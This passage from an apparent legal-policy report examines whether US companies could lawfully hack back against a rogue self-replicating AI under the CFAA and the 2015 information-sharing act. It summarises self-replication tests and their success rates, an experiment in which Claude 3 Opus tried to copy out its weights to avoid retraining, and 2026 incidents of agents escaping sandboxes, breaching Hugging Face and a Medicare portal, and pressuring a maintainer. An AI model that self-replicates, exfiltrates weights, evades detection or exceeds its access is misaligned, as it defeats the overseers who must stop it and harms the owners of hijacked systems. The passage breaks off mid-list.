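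The gap over defensive measures came up only in written answers after the hearing. Rinaldo wanted Congress to protect companies that act in good faith, including by "deploying automated defensive measures". Kuehn wrote that companies worry about crossing legal lines when they use decoys, redirect malicious traffic or plant files that send information back to them. She blamed the act for prohibiting "damage" without defining it, but the act says "substantially harms". "Damage" is a term from the CFAA, which defines it. If a representative of security executives confuses the two laws, companies probably do too.

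All four witnesses supported renewal, and none described a lawsuit over a defensive measure. The gap may have deterred companies from using some measures, but the hearing produced little evidence of how often this happened.

### Crimes outside the company's own network

Once a company enters a stranger's machine without permission, the act no longer helps it and the CFAA applies. That law covers practically every computer connected to the internet, including many in other countries. Hacking back could involve several of its offenses:

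| What the company does | Longest prison term for a first offense |
|---|---|
| Enters a computer without permission and obtains information | One year, or five in aggravated cases, such as hacking for financial gain or taking information worth over $5,000 |
| Sends code or commands that intentionally cause damage without permission | One year, or ten if it causes a listed harm |
| Enters without permission and recklessly causes damage | One year, or five if it causes a listed harm |
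| Enters without permission and causes damage and loss, even without recklessness | One year |

The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 within a year, damage to ten or more computers within a year, physical injury, and a threat to public health or safety. The maximum prison sentence rises to 20 years if someone who intentionally damages a computer also recklessly causes serious injury, and to life if they recklessly cause death.

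The CFAA defines "damage" as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Unlike the 2015 act, it does not require the harm to be substantial. Stopping a rogue AI on a stranger's server would count because it makes a program unavailable. Deleting the company's own stolen files would also count, since the definition does not depend on who owns the data.

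A court can fine a company up to $500,000 for a felony, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. The employees who did the hacking, and the executives who approved it, can go to prison. Hiring a contractor to do the hacking does not avoid criminal liability, because the CFAA also punishes conspiracy.

The server's owner can also sue. A suit usually requires at least $5,000 in losses within one year, counting the cost of investigating the intrusion and restoring the system. If a small hosting company pays a consultant $300 an hour for 20 hours to investigate a stranger's login to its server, it has lost $6,000 and can sue, even if the intruder changed nothing. It must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

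The CFAA makes an exception for lawfully authorized investigative, protective or intelligence work by law enforcement and US intelligence agencies. It has no similar exception for a company that is attacked, even if the company reports the attack to the FBI.

Every state also has its own computer crime statute. The 2015 act overrides these statutes only for activities it authorizes, which do not include hacking back, so a company that hacks back remains subject to them.

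### What counts as authorization

The CFAA does not define "authorization", and for years courts disagreed about whether someone with a valid password could break the law by using it for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court settled much of this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work.

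The Court held, by six votes to three, that Van Buren had not violated the CFAA. It ruled that a person "exceeds authorized access" by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files or folders. The Court compared this to a gate that is either up or down. Van Buren was allowed to access the information he obtained, so his improper motive did not matter.

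By the same logic, if a bad motive does not turn authorized access into a violation, a good motive should not excuse a company that hacks back without authorization. This is an inference, since the Court's case was not about self-defense, but it fits the text of the statute, which bases liability on whether access was authorized and makes no exception for good intentions.

The Court left open whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, count as gates, or whether contracts and policies do too. In 2022, in a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, a federal appeals court concluded that the ban on access "without authorization" probably does not apply to web pages open to everyone. A company could therefore argue that it may read files an attacker has left on a public web page. It could not make that argument about a server that requires a password, even if it found the password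 in malware on its own network, because the server's owner has not given it permission.

### Official advice and foreign law

The Justice Department's *Best Practices for Victim Response and Reporting of Cyber Incidents*, revised in 2018, advises victims not to hack back by accessing, damaging or impairing another system that appears to be involved in an attack. It warns that doing so is probably illegal whatever the motive, and that many attacks come through computers whose owners are victims themselves.

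This advice is not law, but the Justice Department, which issued it, also decides whom to prosecute under the CFAA. Under its 2022 charging policy, prosecutors should not bring cases over good-faith security research, defined as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. Breaking into an attacker's server to shut it down would be hard to fit into that definition. A defendant also could not enforce the policy in court, and the server's owner could still sue.

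A company may not know which country's law it is breaking, since attackers often route their traffic through several countries. More than 70 countries have joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which requires them to criminalize unauthorized access and interference with data. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 punishes unauthorized access with up to two years in prison, and unauthorized acts meant to impair a computer with up to ten. Congress cannot waive foreign laws through the 2015 act's "notwithstanding" clause, so even a company working on its own servers in London has to check British law.

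### Could self-defense excuse it?

A few lawyers have argued that hacking back might be legal in some cases. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, debated the question with the law professors Orin Kerr and Eugene Volokh in *The Hackback Debate* in 2012.

Baker argued that because the CFAA doesn't define "authorization", a victim's rights in its stolen data might authorize it to follow the data onto the thief's machine. Kerr replied that the CFAA protects computers, so permission has to come from whoever controls the computer. Kerr's argument is stronger, because on Baker's view anyone whose data sat on a company's server could claim some right to break in and get it.

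Volokh's argument is harder to dismiss. The law has long allowed people to use reasonable force to protect their property, and courts apply defenses such as self-defense even to criminal statutes that do not mention them. They might likewise accept defense of property in a CFAA case. The 2015 act does not rule this out, because section 1505 preserves "otherwise applicable common law" defenses.

Most lawyers would still tell a client not to count on a necessity defense. No court is known to have accepted one for hacking back. In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), the Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts may recognize a necessity defense that Congress did not write into a statute. A prosecutor could also point out that Congress considered hacking back in 2015 and declined to authorize it.

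Courts that accept a necessity defense usually require the defendant to show that the harm was imminent and that there was no reasonable lawful alternative. A company under attack usually has lawful alternatives, such as disconnecting the affected machines, blocking the traffic, or calling the host and the FBI. If thieves have already copied its data, breaking into their server may be too late to prevent the harm. The defense would be strongest if an attack were about to shut down a hospital's ventilators, nothing on the hospital's own network could stop it, and the host could not be reached.

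The company might have to pay for the damage even then. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a standard case in American law schools, a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm to save it, and the waves damaged the dock by driving the ship against it. Minnesota's supreme court thought the crew had acted reasonably but made the ship's owner pay for the damage. A hospital that damaged an innocent host's server to save its patients might likewise have to pay.

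### Has anyone been prosecuted?

No US company is publicly known to have faced criminal charges for hacking back. In 2010 the New York Times reported that Google's engineers, while tracing an attack on the company, had gained access to a computer in Taiwan that they suspected was the source. In 2014 Bloomberg reported that the FBI was looking into whether American banks had arranged for someone to disable servers Iran was using to attack them. Neither case led to public charges.

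This record is weak evidence that hacking back is safe. Criminals rarely complain to the police when someone breaks into their servers, innocent hosts may never find out who did it, and companies that hack back have good reason to keep quiet. Prosecutors may also be reluctant to charge the victim of a crime, at least while the damage is small, but they might be less reluctant if a company took down a hospital's server by mistake. Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills to permit some forms of hacking back, which suggests that they do not think the CFAA already allows it. Because federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, a company that hacks back this year could still be charged in 2031.

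## Could an AI keep itself running on machines its developer does not control?

A company would have reason to consider hacking back against an AI only if the AI could keep running where its developer cannot switch it off. In 2026 researchers showed that freely downloadable models can break into weakly defended test servers, copy themselves there and start the copies. They have not shown that a model can keep itself running this way on the open internet, and there is no publicly known case of one doing so.

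### The rogue replication scenario

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described the danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). As Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) recount in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, METR treated AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. To live independently of its developer, an AI would have to:

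1. get a copy of its weights, by stealing them from its developer or, if the developer has published them, by downloading them;
2. obtain computers, by renting them or hijacking other people's;
3. pay for any it rents, with money it has earned or stolen;
4. copy the weights and supporting software onto the new machines and start them;
5. keep enough copies running as people find and delete others.

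An AI that hijacks all its machines can skip the rent, but then it depends on their owners not noticing.

A person could also release a self-copying AI agent on purpose. Air and colleagues think criminals and state-backed hackers have reasons to do so, since they already use malware that spreads by itself. A hospital with a copy on its server has much the same problem whoever released it.

### Accounts and weights

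Most people use the strongest models through an online service. The weights stay in the developer's data centers, and the customer's software sends requests there. An AI agent consists of a model and a program called a harness, which gives the model its task and carries out its commands. The model and the harness can run on different machines.

Suppose an agent's harness is running on a hijacked server while its model runs at OpenAI or Anthropic. The developer can stop the agent by closing the account it uses. The harness stays on the server until someone removes it, but it no longer has a model to direct it.

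If the weights are on the hijacked server, closing an account will not stop the model. The developer may know exactly which model is running and still have no way to turn it off. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are in this position from the day of release.

Open-weight models are also becoming more dangerous. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple techniques got around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber capability.

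### Tests before 2026

Early tests mostly did not require the AI to break into another machine. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models, from Meta and Alibaba, launched working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The critique *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* pointed out that the copies ran on a separate filesystem, which is much easier to reach than a stranger's server. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reported that in a broader Fudan study, 11 of 32 models copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed".

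In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, introduced RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model can obtain computers and money, get weights out of a developer's systems, set up copies and keep them running. The seven leading models the institute tested did well at obtaining computing power, for instance by working through a cloud company's sign-up pages, but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines.

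The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed more than half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, where a pass meant at least one success in ten attempts. That is a generous standard for an AI that might get only one chance before someone notices it. AISI also warned that a model able to do every part separately might still fail to do them in sequence.

AI models' success rate on self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to AISI figures cited by Air and colleagues. Over roughly the same period, the leading developers gave this ability less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic had once made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards, but removed that trigger by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

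### Breaking in and copying

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade published the first test that combined breaking into a computer with making a full copy of a model there. They gave an agent one computer and a single prompt. A second computer ran a website with one security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, get login details, take control of the second computer, and set up a working copy of a model and its harness on it. The researchers counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

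The Claude models could not access their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The Qwen models copied their own weights.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the target | Started a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% |
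| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |

In 2025, breaking into these easy targets was already simpler than moving the weights onto them. Claude Opus 4 took control every time but usually failed to move the weights, while Opus 4.6 almost always moved them. OpenAI's models also improved, from a 0% success rate with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. Developers have since released stronger models, so these rates are probably too low for the best models available in December 2026.

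The table leaves out the many runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of its 124 runs and GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82. But the refusals depended on how the researchers described the task, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

The researchers then tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, started Qwen3.6-27B on the first, and did not intervene again. The model broke into the second machine and installed itself there. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy to the fourth, each exploiting a different security flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes a machine. The last copy was working when the researchers stopped the test.

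This demonstration showed that a chain of copies is possible, but most attempts fail. In the group's repeated trials with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

### Copies on household devices

The Palisade models needed servers with expensive graphics chips. Zhou and Freeman (2026) at Anthropic asked whether cheap household electronics would be enough, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

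*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that a version of Google's Gemma 4 ran at 0.39 tokens a second when split across 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each. The model has 26 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and no single box had enough memory for all of it. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so the model wrote about 18 words a minute, slower than most people type.

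In the second experiment, researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and placed a self-copying AI program on one. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from Zhipu, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but could not carry out the whole process. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, the smaller models' success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later generations.

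Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Nobody had publicly confirmed this by early December. GLM-5.2 itself succeeded only in a simplified test, so matching it would not show that a small model could succeed in realistic conditions.

### What the tests leave out

Palisade made the break-ins easy. Its target websites had no firewall, no limit on repeated attempts and no intrusion detection, and each stored login details that a real website would rarely expose. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, called such test environments "soft jelly" and expected a moderately well-monitored company network to be a much harder target.

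Anthropic's test was easier still in one respect, because the devices did not ask for a password. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system project, objected that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the researchers instructed them to spread, and that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Zhou and Freeman accept part of this, calling the results an upper bound and writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Kurtzer's objections weaken the claim that a replicator is months away, but a device without a password is a realistic target, since cheap electronics are often badly secured.

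Several steps remain largely untested from end to end:

- **Finding machines.** Palisade told its agents where the next target was. On the internet an AI would have to find servers that have suitable chips, are reachable and have a flaw it can exploit. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main bottleneck.
- **Paying for them.** Neither experiment required a model to earn money and keep up its rent.
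- **Stealing a leading model's weights.** The Claude and GPT models in Palisade's test copied another developer's public weights. A closed model would first have to get its own out of a guarded data center.
- **Surviving a search.** Nobody in either experiment was trying to remove the copies.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small unauthorized operations inside those companies but could not protect them from determined efforts to shut them down. The models have improved since March, so that limit may not hold for long.

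The Palisade agents copied themselves because the researchers told them to, so the result does not show that an AI would try on its own. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests through 2025. But models have tried under pressure. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity, it tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group.

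### What AI agents did on outside machines in 2026

In the best-documented incident, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped from a closed test environment in July, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly looking for answers to the test. One agent also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and kept access there for later attacks.

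OpenAI found in its technical investigation that its agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers. In a separate investigation, METR counted roughly 700 agents attacking over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were responsible until July 20.

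OpenAI could still stop the agents. They had left stolen logins and tools on outside machines, but by the company's account they were working from its own test runs. OpenAI began halting those runs on July 19 and later quarantined the weights of the main model involved.

In two other incidents, AI agents also acted on other people's systems while, as far as is publicly known, their models ran elsewhere. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In a July test by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

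Anthropic also disclosed in July that Mythos 5 and an internal research model had gained unauthorized access to real systems during testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet.

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes breaking into a system and breaking out of containment from full escape. Sourbut judged that the first two had happened by October 2026 but that full escape was still hypothetical. The incidents bring full escape somewhat closer, because an agent that can take over servers to get test answers could use the same access to install a model.

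### How many copies could run, and where

Whether an AI could do this depends mostly on the size of the model. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly one byte for each parameter. Transferring it would take 16 minutes over a data center connection of one gigabit a second, or 13 hours over a home connection uploading at 20 megabits a second.

Nolan reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights would fill about 5,000 gigabytes, and holding them in memory would take more than 60 top-end 80-gigabyte chips. At the rates Air and colleagues quote, renting those chips would cost around $160 to $250 an hour for one copy. One expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that, for this reason, a model as powerful as Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself.

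Smaller models are far cheaper to run. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so 1,000 copies would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. A well-funded criminal group might be able to afford that for a while. An AI would have to raise the money itself, and its payments would leave a trail that cloud companies and banks could follow. Hijacking other people's servers would avoid the rental cost, but only a small share of internet-facing servers have suitable chips, and owners tend to notice when expensive hardware is busy.

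Household devices are plentiful and poorly monitored. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on such devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days and never lost a device, it would spread from one device to about 1,000 in a month and a million in two months. But if each working copy needed 15 television boxes, as Gemma did, a million boxes would hold fewer than 70,000 copies, all of them extremely slow. Growth would also level off as the program ran out of vulnerable devices or owners unplugged them.

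A network of powerful and weak machines could get around some of these limits. CleverHans, a machine learning security lab, describes an experimental AI worm that spreads through servers, office computers and small devices. The weaker machines send their prompts to hijacked machines with graphics chips, so not every infected device has to run its own model. This lets the worm spread further, but it gives defenders a better target, because shutting down one powerful machine could leave many weak ones without a model.

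### Why removal gets harder as copies spread

A single copy of the AI is easy to stop once whoever runs the machine knows about it, because they can turn the machine off. If there are many copies, defenders have to find them all, because any copy they miss may replicate again.

A model at work leaves signs, such as a large file transfer, heavy use of graphics chips or scanning of nearby computers. Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious. But customers of companies that rent out computers for AI do this every day. The copies in Palisade's tests also varied in how they moved their files and set themselves up, which makes them harder to catch with a single search pattern. Some agents downloaded public weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the previous machine, though the researchers had not suggested it.

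An AI could also copy itself faster than companies usually detect intrusions. Each copy in the Palisade study took 30 to 60 minutes, while the security firm Mandiant put the median time for companies to detect an intrusion at 10 days. Defenders would probably notice a noisy AI sooner than a quiet human intruder, but they would have to detect it much sooner to keep up.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the think tank RAND, examines three measures against a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide. The United States might be able to take each of them alone and at short notice. They are setting off nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to disable electronics, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialized AI to hunt the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none was reliable and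 each risked enormous collateral damage.

Governments might not know at first that an attack came from a rogue AI. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants playing senior US national security officials responded to a global cyberattack and learned only about a week into the game that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. Working out who or what was responsible emerged as a key need. A company investigating an attack on its own network would have the same difficulty and much less information.

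Vermeer's paper does not cover more local responses, which are the ones private companies can carry out. Some of those companies will own the machines the copies are running on.

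## Would the act treat a rogue AI as a cybersecurity threat?

A rogue AI that attacks computers, or runs on ones it has hijacked, fits the 2015 act's definition of a cybersecurity threat. A rogue AI that earns money, rents servers and attacks nobody probably does not. This matters to any company that finds a copy on its machines, because the act lets companies monitor systems, run defensive measures and share warnings only for a "cybersecurity purpose".

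That purpose can be to fix a security vulnerability. The U.S. Code's *§ 650. Definitions* describes a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software or procedure that could help defeat a security control, such as a password check. A company that patches a flaw therefore has a cybersecurity purpose even if the company is not under attack. But to act against the AI itself, a company generally needs the AI's conduct to qualify as a threat.

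Courts do not appear to have applied these definitions to an AI, so any answer about a borderline case is an untested reading of the act's text.

### The definition, clause by clause

An action on or through an information system counts as a cybersecurity threat only if it "may result in an unauthorized effort" to harm a system or its data and the First Amendment does not protect it.

The definition of a cybersecurity threat calls for an "action" but doesn't specify an actor or require intent, so nobody has to decide whether an AI can intend anything or whether a person is behind it. Starting a model, copying it or using it to scan a network is an action, but a model's weights sitting unused on a disk are not. Those actions all happen on or through a computer, so they easily meet that part of the definition.

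The First Amendment clause keeps protected speech out of the definition of a cybersecurity threat. An AI that floods a forum with political opinions might raise a question under the clause, since the law on AI-written speech is unsettled, but an AI that breaks into a computer would not. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote that hackers could not use the clause to "cloak their criminal actions", such as stealing information or destroying property.

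The words "may result in" require only that the action create the possibility of an effort to do harm, and the effort can fail. An AI that tries 10,000 passwords and guesses none of them already meets that standard. The definition sets no minimum probability, so people could argue over whether it covers an AI that has not attacked anyone yet.

It is also unclear whose permission makes an effort "authorized", though the natural candidate is whoever controls the affected system. A developer would have a weak argument that everything a rogue AI does is unauthorized because it goes against the developer's wishes. The word "unauthorized" describes an effort to harm a system or its data, and renting a server is not such an effort.

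Finally, the harm must be to computers or data. An AI that commits fraud by persuading a pensioner to mail it a check has not damaged the security of any information system.

### Four situations

A rogue AI that attacks the company's own network is clearly a cybersecurity threat under the act. The company can monitor its systems for the AI, block it and share the findings.

**The AI runs on servers it broke into.** This is also clearly a threat, because the break-in compromised the servers' security and the AI is using memory and chips that their owner needs. The act's definition covers harm to any information system, so the threat does not have to be aimed at the company that notices it. Under the act, a bank that spots a hijacked server at a university could share the server's address, but it would still need the university's written consent to clean the server.

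**The AI rents servers with stolen money.** Whether this is a cybersecurity threat is arguable and may depend on how the AI got the servers. If it took over another customer's cloud account, it is using that customer's servers without permission, which is much like a break-in. If it instead hacked into a cryptocurrency wallet and used the money to open its own account, the theft was a cybersecurity threat, but the rental may not be. The host agreed to provide the server, and the Senate committee meant to exclude authorized activities. The host may have to give the stolen money back, but nobody has interfered with its computers.

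The host could reply that the AI deceived it into agreeing. The host could also rely on the words "may result in", because an AI that hacked someone to pay this month's rent may do so again next month. The second argument is stronger because it depends on what this particular AI has already done.

**A rogue AI that rents servers with money it earned and attacks nobody** may not count as a cybersecurity threat under the act. Suppose the AI writes software for clients who do not know they have hired a machine, and pays its bills on time. The host has authorized it to use the servers, and heavy use alone would not make it a threat.

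A court would probably want some evidence that a rogue AI was likely to attack before treating it as a cybersecurity threat. A company could argue that any AI evading its developer may eventually attack someone to avoid being shut down. That fear is reasonable, but if the mere possibility of an attack were enough, every customer with a hacking tool would count as a threat.

The company would have a better argument if the AI had stolen its own weights. The definition of a threat covers harm to information as well as to systems, and a developer's unpublished weights are confidential information. Copying them out of the developer's data center would be a threat, and each further copy would arguably continue it. The argument fails for open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

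A host will rarely know that an AI on its servers is harmless. The act allows defensive measures against a suspected threat, but does not define how strong the suspicion must be. If the AI turns out not to be a threat, the host can still end the rental under its contract. But if the host also searched other customers' servers for more copies, it has a weaker claim to the act's protection for that search.

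### Does breaking a cloud contract count?

An AI that rents a server will probably break the host's rules, for instance by signing up under a false name. But the act doesn't treat an action as a cybersecurity threat if it "solely" breaks consumer terms of service or a consumer license, so companies can't use the act against customers for that alone.

The word "solely" keeps the exclusion narrow. The Senate committee noted that many terms of service ban conduct that would also be a cybersecurity threat, and that such conduct still counts as a threat. CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) cites Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's model to perform 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign. That use would break any AI company's terms, but it was also an attack on other people's systems, so the exclusion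 would not apply.

A commercial cloud contract is probably not a consumer one. Section 650 does not define "consumer", but American consumer laws generally use the word for people who buy things for personal, family or household use, which a business renting a thousand servers is not doing. The contract is harder to classify when a cloud company rents small servers to hobbyists for a few dollars a month, often through the same sign-up page that businesses use. Whether a rogue AI has a consumer contract might therefore depend on whether it posed as a hobbyist or a start-up.

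Whether the AI signs up as a consumer or a business usually would not change the result. The exclusion for consumer agreements does not apply to a commercial contract, but the AI's conduct must still meet the main definition of a cybersecurity threat. Breaking a rule against false names does not by itself threaten a computer, so an AI that pays for the machines it rents and attacks nobody probably falls outside the definition under either kind of contract.

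### What companies could share about a rogue AI

The act protects the sharing of information only if it is a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure. The definition of an indicator lists several kinds of information. Most evidence of an attack by an AI fits one of them, but evidence about the AI itself is harder to classify.

| Information | Closest category in the act | Fit |
|---|---|---|
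| Address of a server that controls hijacked machines | Malicious command and control | Clear |
| The AI's method of breaking in, or the flaw it exploits | Method of defeating a security control, or security vulnerability | Clear |
| A description of what it stole | Harm caused by an incident | Clear |
| Patterns in how it opens accounts and pays for servers | Any other attribute of a threat | Arguable after an attack, poor before one |
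| A digital fingerprint of its weights | Any other attribute of a threat | Arguable, but poor for a widely used public model |
| The weights themselves | Any other attribute of a threat | Poor |
| Signs of misalignment in tests, with no attack | Security vulnerability, in some cases | Usually poor |

A control server's address is an indicator only if the control is unauthorized. If an AI lawfully rents ten servers and directs them from an eleventh, the eleventh server's address does not reveal "malicious" command and control as the act defines it.

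Account patterns could be the most useful evidence for finding copies of a rogue AI on rented machines. Several cloud companies might notice new customers who sign up within minutes of each other, pay from related accounts and immediately load the same model. These patterns fit only the act's catch-all category, which covers an attribute of a threat "if disclosure of such attribute is not otherwise prohibited by law". A cloud company would have to check privacy laws before relying on that category. It would also have to remove unrelated personal information, which could include the name of a person whose credit card the AI had stolen.

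Companies already exchange malware files, but a rogue AI's weights may not qualify as an indicator they can share under the act. An indicator has to be "necessary to describe or identify" the threat, and a short fingerprint can identify a file without giving anyone a working copy. Sharing the weights would also put the AI on more machines. Even a fingerprint is of limited use if thousands of innocent customers run the same public model.

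Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Suppose a developer finds during testing that its model lies about its work. The developer authorized the tests and ran them on its own computers, so they reveal no unauthorized effort to harm a system. The finding could still describe a security vulnerability if other companies use a product that includes the model. For example, a coding agent's tendency to switch off security logs is an attribute of software that could defeat a security control. The developer could reasonably claim the act's protection for warning customers about that tendency, but would have a much weaker claim for warning them that the model flatters its users.

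Developers can share such findings without the act, and often publish them. But a company that shares information outside the act's categories gives up the act's protection from lawsuits. That is a bigger deterrent for a cloud company with confidential customer records than for a developer describing its own tests.

### How much does the silence on AI matter?

According to CNAS, neither the act nor the Department of Homeland Security's guidance on it mentions AI, though the department updated the guidance in November 2025. CNAS argues that companies are unsure which AI problems the act covers and share less information as a result.

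The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) in November. Experts consulted for the report named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge in using AI for defense, and better sharing of threat information is one of its 16 policy options. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) adds that, according to GAO, the act's age makes it difficult to report threats specific to AI, and that experts blamed companies' reluctance to share information about AI tools on uncertainty over liability.

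This is evidence that companies are uncertain, but it does not show how many warnings they have withheld. People also directed both attacks in GAO's summary. In one, attackers used several AI agents to test malicious code against security products. In the other, a low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services to exploit stolen passwords on poorly protected devices. The existing definition probably covers both attacks, but it is much less certain to cover an AI that hides from its developer without attacking anyone.

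### What the renewal bills would change

Neither of the U.S. Senate's ten-year renewal bills mentions AI, so neither would settle the question. The *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Extension Act* (2025) would change only the expiry date. The *Extending Expired Cybersecurity Authorities Act* (2025) would also make the renewal retroactive and rename the law the Protecting America from Cyber Threats Act.

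The House's Widespread Information Management for the Welfare of Infrastructure and Government Act, or WIMWIG Act, does. Representative Andrew Garbarino of New York offered its text in September 2025 as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). It would:

- make clear that companies may use AI to share indicators and to remove personal information from them;
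- add security vulnerabilities in AI to the definition of a cyber threat indicator, including flaws that reach a company through its suppliers;
- give selected people at organizations that own or operate AI one-time access to classified threat information;
- direct the government to prioritize sending useful warnings to owners and operators of AI, among others.

These changes would help a developer report a flaw in its model or a cloud company receive a warning quickly. But they treat AI only as a tool for defenders or a technology that attackers might exploit. They leave the definitions of "cybersecurity threat", "cybersecurity purpose" and "defensive measure" unchanged, so it would remain doubtful whether the AI that rents servers and attacks nobody counts as a cybersecurity threat.

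The WIMWIG Act returned in 2026, when the House Armed Services Committee (2026) listed it among proposed amendments to the annual defense bill. The Record's *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes* reported that the House passed the bill in July, 216 to 212, with the WIMWIG Act included. A bipartisan AI proposal released by House members in May would also renew the 2015 act through 2035, but it had gained little support by July.

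Other proposals would expand what companies can share. Michael Daniel told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. He still wants Congress to add distillation attacks, in which someone repeatedly queries a leading model and uses its answers to train a competing one. The indicators suggested in the CNAS article, which Daniel co-wrote, include unusual query patterns and coordinated attempts to extract a model's abilities. Like a rogue AI on a rented server, a distillation attack may involve paid accounts and no break-in, so the evidence is in how the customer behaves. But a provision limited to distillation would cover a rogue AI only if it was copying another model's abilities.

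The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could add new methods of attack to the definitions or make their language more general. For rogue AI, Congress could add a narrow category for AI systems that keep running after the people responsible for them have tried to stop them. That would let hosts exchange warnings before an attack, without treating every powerful model as a threat. But it would also give companies a new reason to inspect their customers' servers, and a lawfully run AI may look much the same from outside as an escaped one.

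## Which companies could act against it on machines they own or manage?

The own-network limit does not stop a company from switching off a rogue AI on a machine it owns. Companies that manage machines for clients can also act if the clients have consented in writing, as they usually have. Together, these companies could lawfully stop an AI in many of the places it might run. Finding it in time would be harder, and none of them could force an uncooperative foreign host to help.

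### One AI on four kinds of machine

Suppose an AI has copied its own weights out of its developer's data center and is now attacking a hospital. It uses four kinds of machine:

- a large US cloud, where it rents servers with a stolen credit card;
- an engineering firm's server, which it hijacked for the graphics chips;
- home routers and PCs, most of them too weak to run the model, which relay its commands and hide where the attacks come from;
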